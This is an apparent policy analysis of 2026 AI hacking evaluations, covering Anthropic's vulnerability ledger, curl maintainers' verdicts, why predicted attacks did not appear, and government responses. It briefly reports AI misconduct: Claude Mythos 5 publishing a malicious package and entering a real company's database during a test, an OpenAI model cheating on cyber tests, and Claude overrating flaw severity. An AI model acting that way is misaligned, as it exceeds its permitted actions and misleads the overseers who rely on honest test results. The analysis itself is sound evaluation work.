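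Dividing either number of fixes by 37,966 would be misleading, because that total includes every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. The share of real flaws among the other 83% may be higher or lower, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample.

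VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that others are finding the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates still count against Anthropic, because its totals had included the same bugs more than once, but they show nothing about rival researchers.

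The ledger covers only open-source software, so it would omit any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found with the model and quietly fixed in its own products. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, a figure that outsiders cannot check.

### What maintainers thought of the reports

The most detailed account comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In May, output from Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl. One was a real security flaw, of low severity.

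In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 more. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a change that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% of the cases were security flaws. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also noted that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

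Anthropic's model, Claude, also overstated the severity of the flaws it found across the project. Among published flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

So many people and tools have already searched curl that new flaws are unusually hard to find. Results from curl are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws Mythos Preview would find in neglected software, but they are useful for comparing it with rival tools. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's system then found six security flaws within days that were later published. Fort's article appears on Aisle's own site, but Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that Aisle has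 found more flaws in curl than anyone else, 35 in about a year.

Ten weeks after the empty result in August, Anthropic's scanner reported 41 real problems in curl, so the earlier result did not show that the code was clean or that Anthropic's models had nothing left to find. Some of the problems may have been new, because curl changes every day. The rest suggest that the number of flaws found depends heavily on how people set up the search, as scores on hacking tests do.

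### Whether the predicted attacks came

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number is a weak test of Anthropic's warning. Anthropic reported these flaws so that developers could fix them, and the project was meant to keep attacks on them rare. The warning was about flaws that attackers would find with similar models, which the count excludes because nobody would credit them to Anthropic.

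Attacks in which criminals used AI provide better evidence. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole login tokens from more than 40 organisations, and attackers reportedly broke into 24 firewalls in October. These cases show that attackers now use AI agents in real operations. The public accounts do not show that either attack needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview, or that such attacks have become much more common.

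Some of the clearest damage by a model of this class involved no malicious user. During a test, its successor, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package and entered a real security company's database. The April announcement had focused instead on people misusing such models.

### Six explanations for the gap

When tests show a dangerous ability and little harm follows, an assessor should ask what each possible explanation predicts that the others do not.

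| Possible explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The developer overstated the ability | Outsiders who repeat the developer's tests get much worse results |
| The tests were too easy | The model fails once testers add features of real networks |
| Safeguards and restricted access worked | Attacks rise soon after people can use an equally able model freely |
| Defenders acted on the warning | Attackers succeed against organisations that did not install the fixes and fail against similar ones that did |
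| Attackers are slow, or another step holds them up | Attackers have the model but use it for other work, or break in and then get stuck |
| Nobody noticed the harm | Later investigations uncover attacks from the quiet period |

**Overstatement** explains little of the gap in the Mythos case. Anthropic's claim about exploits, which are what attackers need, held up. However, the company overstated the severity of the flaws and has not shown that the model was far better than others at finding them.

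The evidence that the tests were easy is stronger. UK AISI did not publish a test of Mythos Preview on a hardened network, but it later tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as modestly better at hacking. Mythos 5 failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so Mythos Preview would very likely have failed too. As UK AISI had warned, Mythos Preview's success in April was therefore weak evidence of danger to well-designed networks, but it still matters for the many companies whose networks are small and weakly defended.

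Restricted access is almost enough by itself to explain the lack of attacks using Mythos Preview in the first few months. Only about 50 organisations had the model at first, and Anthropic added about 150 in June after checking them. The lack of attacks is therefore almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it. In October Anthropic was still reserving its least restricted access for approved security professionals.

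GPT-5.5 is a better comparison because many more people could use it. But it was probably less capable than the version of Mythos Preview that partners had, and only weeks had passed when sceptics first made the argument.

Open-weight models provide the most useful comparison. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 in late July. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's ranges, followed in early November. If restrictions had been the main obstacle to attacks on small, weakly defended networks, those attacks should have begun to rise in the autumn and should rise faster in 2027. The evidence so far covers about four months of Kimi K3, which rarely succeeds, and one month of the more capable K3.1 Pro.

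**Action by defenders.** In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. But a fix prevents an attack only if customers install it and an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Other people do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have reported the latest batch to curl if Anthropic had not. Nobody has published a comparison of attacks on organisations that did and did not install these fixes, so there is no estimate of how much harm the fixes prevented.

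**Slow attackers and other obstacles.** Anthropic's records of banned accounts fit this explanation fairly well, since few of those users got as far as using Claude to move around inside a network, but the records cover only one company's service. Criminals may have no reason to adopt a new method while stolen passwords and fake invoices still bring in money. Extortionists also have to collect payment, and an exploit does not help them do that.

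Undetected harm cannot explain the absence of a wave of extortion, because victims notice when their files are locked. Espionage could easily go undetected, because the attacker tries to stay unnoticed. Anthropic took half a year to find a break-in by one of its own models, even with full transcripts to search. An ordinary company has much less evidence to search, so investigators may still be finding 2026 intrusions years from now.

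These explanations can all be partly true. Restricted access was probably the main reason for the lack of harm in spring, but it became less important as comparable open-weight models appeared. The more likely reasons for the lack of harm in autumn are that well-run networks were harder to attack than the systems in the April tests and that attackers were slow to change their methods. This judgement is based on little evidence, and a few good investigations could overturn it.

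### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. If Anthropic's announcement led companies to fix the flaws that attackers would have used, critics would cite the low number of attacks over the next year as proof of hype. Judging warnings only by the harm that follows would therefore penalize people for warnings that prevented it.

The opposite mistake is to use this reply to excuse every warning that doesn't come true. Anyone can say that disaster would have struck if people had not listened, but if both an attack and the absence of one count as support, the warning made no prediction.

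As with the PHP flaws, the solution is to look at people who had no protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies install a fix and 1,000 similar companies do not. If attackers break into 2 of the first group and 40 of the second, the danger was real and the fix worked. If they break into 2 of each, the fix cannot be the reason there were so few break-ins. In practice the comparison is imperfect, because companies that ignore updates tend to have other weaknesses too.

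The Mythos record contains a natural group of this kind, the 4,458 flaws that had no patch out of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported by November. If attackers start to exploit many of them, Anthropic can reveal the ledger entries, and the hashes will show that its models had found the same flaws first. If hardly anyone attacks them, even long after equally able models become freely available, the flaws were less useful to attackers than Anthropic believed.

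The length of the quiet period also matters. In another example with invented numbers, an assessor starts out 50% confident in a warning and writes down how likely a quiet period would be if the warning were right and if it were wrong.

| | Quiet for one month | Quiet for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if the warning is right | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of this if the warning is wrong | 99% | 95% |
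| Confidence in the warning afterwards | 48% | 24% |

The last row is the chance in the first row divided by the sum of the two chances, which works because the assessor began at 50%. Confidence in the warning should barely change after a quiet month but fall a good deal after a quiet year. But if the assessor decides after that year that quiet had been 95% likely even if the warning was right, their confidence stays at 50%, and no amount of quiet can lower it. The assessor therefore has to write down the first row in advance.

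Some of Anthropic's predictions were easier to check than others. Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available between late November 2026 and late May 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level on UK AISI's ranges slightly earlier, although matching Mythos 5 there does not show that it writes exploits equally well. Anthropic also warned that the consequences "could be severe", but did not say when, how severe or for whom, so no event could be evidence against the warning.

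The warning could be checked if it were stated as a specific prediction, for example that within a year of a model like K3.1 Pro becoming free to download, twice as many small companies without security staff will lose control of their networks. If that did not happen, the warning's defenders could not credit safeguards, because users can remove them, or security teams, because these companies have none. They could still argue that attackers were slow, but they would have to say how much longer to wait.

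## Wording the finding and acting on it

Most ministers and journalists learn about a test from one or two sentences of a much longer report. Leaving out a few words can turn a limited finding into a false one. In 2026, official responses to hacking risks ranged from advice that companies could ignore to an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. The US government published very little of the evidence behind that order.

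### The parts of a careful finding

A careful finding covers the ability, the conditions, the comparison, what the testers left out and how confident they are. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it might read as follows:

> GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the main administrator's password hash in a simulated, well-secured company network in all 12 attempts. Its cyber safeguards were off, it started with access to internal services but no passwords, and nobody responded to alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about four months earlier, failed every attempt. The test did not cover breaking in from outside, evading a security team or causing damage afterwards. The testers are very confident that the model can do this on this network, but much less confident that it could on others.

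That is too long for a headline but short enough for a minister's briefing.

Confidence is hard to express because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. In its formal assessments, the NCSC assigns each of these terms a set range of probabilities, so a minister who knows the scale will not mistake "likely" for "almost certain".

### What happens when qualifiers disappear

In April, UK AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was at least capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. Each qualifier prevents a particular misunderstanding.

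| Words dropped | What a reader might then believe | Why the test does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| "at least" | The model can do nothing harder | Nobody had tried it on a hardened network, and it was still making progress at the token limit |
| "capable of" | The model attacks companies of its own accord | Testers explicitly told it to attack |
| "small" | It can take over a multinational's network | The simulated network had about 20 machines |
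| "weakly defended" | It can get past a security team | The network had no defenders or defensive software |
| "vulnerable" | It can find a way through any network | Experts had built a route for it to find |
| Access already gained | It can break in from the internet | It started inside the network |

Without qualifiers, the finding becomes "Mythos Preview can attack company networks". That is true of the simulated network, but many readers would think of a real one, such as a bank's.

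Most of the qualifiers limit the claim, but "at least" keeps readers from underestimating the model. Help Net Security made that mistake when it reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks.

The sentence also leaves out the success rate. Calling a model "capable" is accurate after a single success, and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI gave that figure elsewhere in its post, but it would have been safer to include it in the conclusion, which is the part people quote.

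### Headlines and speeches

The headlines about Zero Energy were mostly accurate but left out the test conditions. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes what happened to the test and makes no claim about real companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run rather than the median. Neither headline mentions that the safeguards were off, which UK AISI states in one of the two sentences of its technical report's abstract.

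Both journalists and UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, dropped the conditions. The phrase "blew through" in Constantin's headline came from de Zoete's post on X, which did not mention safeguards, defenders or the starting position.

A short headline can still be precise. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* includes the success rate and makes fairly clear that the target was a test.

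Politicians shorten findings too, though not always. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI without people. They also believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read out both passages with their caveats at a parliamentary hearing the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

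The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), kept some of this caution in its summary. But in the statement written to be quoted, Burnham said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning uncertainty. He had the letter published the same day, so anyone could compare the two.

At the hearing, Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This could be the first official sign of the surge that Anthropic had warned about. Martin had written in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches.

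Burnham did not give the counts, say how much damage the attacks did or explain how anyone decided that AI had assisted them. The statement would be true if the reports rose from 12 in six months to 13 in one month, or from 1,200 to 5,000. Organisations may also have become more likely to suspect AI and report it. The NCSC could make the claim much more useful by publishing both counts and its definition of an AI-assisted attack, neither of which would help an attacker.

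Burnham's office also linked AI to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but investigators had not finished. Speed is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary hacking software is also fast.

### What institutes keep secret

Institutes withhold test questions so that developers cannot train models on them. They withhold working jailbreaks and some biological results because these could help people cause harm. They may also hold secret intelligence about attackers and information that developers gave them in confidence.

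These are good reasons, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a private task is fair, whether a marking guide is correct or whether a company received special treatment. They also cannot tell whether the published results are typical of the unpublished ones. If an institute tests ten models and publishes only the three most striking results, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published number is correct.

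Institutes leave out some details that would help readers a great deal, such as the success rates behind UK AISI's virus-protocol result and the number of novices in its laboratory studies. It's difficult to see how either detail would help anyone make a weapon.

UK AISI was more open about Zero Energy. It published a technical report disclosing the misconfigured router and the missing security features, both of which weaken its main result.

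Institutes could also let outsiders check more without publishing dangerous details. They could release old tasks once they are too easy for current models, or let a few vetted researchers inspect the tasks still in use. They could publish a hash of each confidential report on the day they finish it, as Anthropic does with software flaws. If they later released the report, anyone could confirm that nobody had changed it.

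Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. At the November hearing, Byrne, an MP whose committee had just reported on AI safety, said Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions may have protected legitimate secrets. An evaluator whose work is redacted should at least state what kind of material is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.

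### The British response to Zero Energy

On 1 December, the day UK AISI published its results, the NCSC told all organisations to reassess their cyber risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's main judgements. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

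The NCSC kept the important qualifiers, but its central judgement is still vague. "Possible – perhaps likely" covers a wide range of probabilities, and "a proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them.

Its advice was much more specific:

- Remove internet access from any system that doesn't need it.
- Install updates on the remaining internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.
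- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside.
- Use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

In April, UK AISI recommended only the basics, such as regular updates, access controls and logging. The December advice is more urgent, which fits the stronger evidence.

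Keeping a model out of a network is the first priority because it matters more if the model can take over the network once inside. This holds even though Zero Energy did not test whether a model could break in from the internet. In the invented extortion example, attackers gained 200 footholds and turned 10 of them into takeovers. A model that never failed would turn all 200 into takeovers, so halving the footholds would prevent 100 takeovers instead of 5.

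Most of this advice would be worthwhile even if UK AISI had overestimated the models, because it also protects against ordinary attackers. Updating within hours is the main exception, since a rushed update can cause an outage.

The government also added £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The office did not say how much of this would go to testing.

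### Supporting OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. By the time it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI had rated that model "Critical" outright. UK AISI then said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

"Support" is weaker than "confirm", and it's the right word here, because a test on one simulated network covers only part of OpenAI's definition.

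Evaluators can mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". UK AISI reported that the same model took over a hardened network every time it completed a run. Both findings can be correct, because the targets were different and neither evaluator used an agreed standard of hardening. A minister who read only the two conclusions could easily think they conflicted.

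OpenAI wrote the definition, applied it to its own model and decided what should follow. UK AISI's statement makes the rating more credible but does not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### The American restrictions of June and July 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

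Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to a Reuters story by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners, then ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

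The public evidence for these actions is limited. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Most of what the public knew came from Anthropic, which said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and also present in other companies' models.

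| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What was the danger? | A reported jailbreak, according to Anthropic |
| What harmful help could people get with it? | The government did not say |
| Were other companies' models also vulnerable? | Anthropic said yes, and the government did not explain why it singled out Anthropic |
| Which agencies reviewed the evidence? | There was no review across agencies |
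| What had changed by 30 June? | Anthropic had added safeguards, but it was unclear what had satisfied officials |

The letter gave no details of the jailbreak, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

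Accounts of how the export controls ended also differ. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

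A jailbreak alone would be a weak reason to single out one company, since UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025. To justify treating Anthropic differently, officials would need evidence that this jailbreak was easier to use or unlocked more dangerous help than others did, or that Anthropic's models were more capable than other companies' models. They may have had such evidence, but they did not publish it.

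The remedy also fit the reported problem poorly, because a rule based on nationality would still have let an American criminal use the jailbreak. The rule makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign espionage, and Reuters reported that they were concerned about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. That concern is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 could do.

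In the government's defence, publishing a working jailbreak would have helped people use it, and the Commerce Department normally keeps letters of this kind private. Secrecy could also have been necessary while the weakness was unfixed. That argument became much weaker after 30 June, and the government could then have described the type of harm, how often the technique worked and how Anthropic had fixed it, without revealing the method.

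### What the law allows in December 2026

| | Can the authorities make a developer provide a model for testing? | Can they stop people from using it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No, access is voluntary | No law aimed at frontier models |
| US | Not in general, access depends on agreements | They did so in June through export controls, on an uncertain legal basis |
| EU | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it |

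The British government has sent mixed signals about new legislation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a party conference event that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer Breese quoted said Narayan was overstating the position. Developers who train on unlicensed material in Britain risk a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

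Days later, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Britain now has over a hundred technical experts at UK AISI, but no law that lets them inspect a model.

Parliament had not passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the end of November. Most of the bill covers organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals, water companies and data centres, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The inspection powers over AI companies are in a clause that ministers added in the autumn. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent testing.

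In the United States, the Commerce Department most likely based its order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop particular buyers from getting computer chips, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised questions about whether the government can use export law to control who uses a model. Lifting the controls left those questions unanswered.

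EU law is the clearest of the three. The Commission has powers over models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same worrying test result could therefore lead to advice in London, a private letter in Washington and a legal demand in Brussels. Companies and the public can plan around the European process more easily because the law sets out the powers in advance. The American order took effect much faster than a formal evaluation could, which would matter in an emergency.

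### Disputes over independence

The most basic criticism of the institutes is that they depend on the companies they assess. A company that dislikes a finding could offer less access next time, and testers who know this may soften their wording. There is some evidence against this fear. In July, UK AISI published results showing that an OpenAI model had tried to cheat in the institute's cyber tests more often than any other model. OpenAI still gave the institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

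That example cannot show what UK AISI chose not to publish. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran for only four days, from 10 to 13 November, and the public results appeared about two weeks after the model's release. A legal right of access would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. Burnham has also suggested that independent experts could work inside the companies. They would see much more there, but after years alongside a company's staff they may start to share its assumptions.

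Another criticism is that institutes in different countries use different methods. A government choosing between CAISI's eight-month estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag and UK AISI's five-month estimate may not realise that the institutes measured different abilities. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 avoided this problem because both institutes endorsed the same results.

Complete standardisation would create a different risk, since every institute would share the same blind spots. Institutes would do better to run a small common set of tests, so that their results are comparable, and keep designing others separately. They should also agree on what terms such as "hardened" and "weakly defended" mean.

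Critics also see political pressure in the institutes' changing names. Both the British and American bodies dropped "safety" in 2025. When ministers renamed the British institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the renaming did affect what it studies. The American body's third name followed a presidential instruction about vocabulary.

A new name is poor evidence that an institute has changed its findings. UK AISI has continued to publish uncomfortable results since 2025, including an account of how its own test put real people at risk. But both bodies are part of government, and politicians can influence when they publish. Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its letter on the day he announced his plans for international talks on AI. The timing did not make the letter less accurate, but the institute would look more independent if it published on a fixed schedule.

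The criticism of CAISI's work on Chinese models is more serious. CAISI, which has assessed at least four of them, belongs to the department that controls exports to China. A finding that Chinese models are far behind, unsafe or expensive could help American companies sell their own models and help officials argue that export controls are working.

CAISI has good answers to part of this. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, which makes them a natural choice. UK AISI, which has a less obvious interest in American trade policy, also found that DeepSeek lagged. These points make it unlikely that the lag was invented for political reasons.

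Some objections remain. CAISI chose which American model to use in its cost comparison, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. CAISI could remove much of the suspicion by publishing results for American models in the same format and letting a foreign institute run the private tasks. Until then, the findings that UK AISI has reproduced deserve more weight than those that rest on CAISI's private tests alone.
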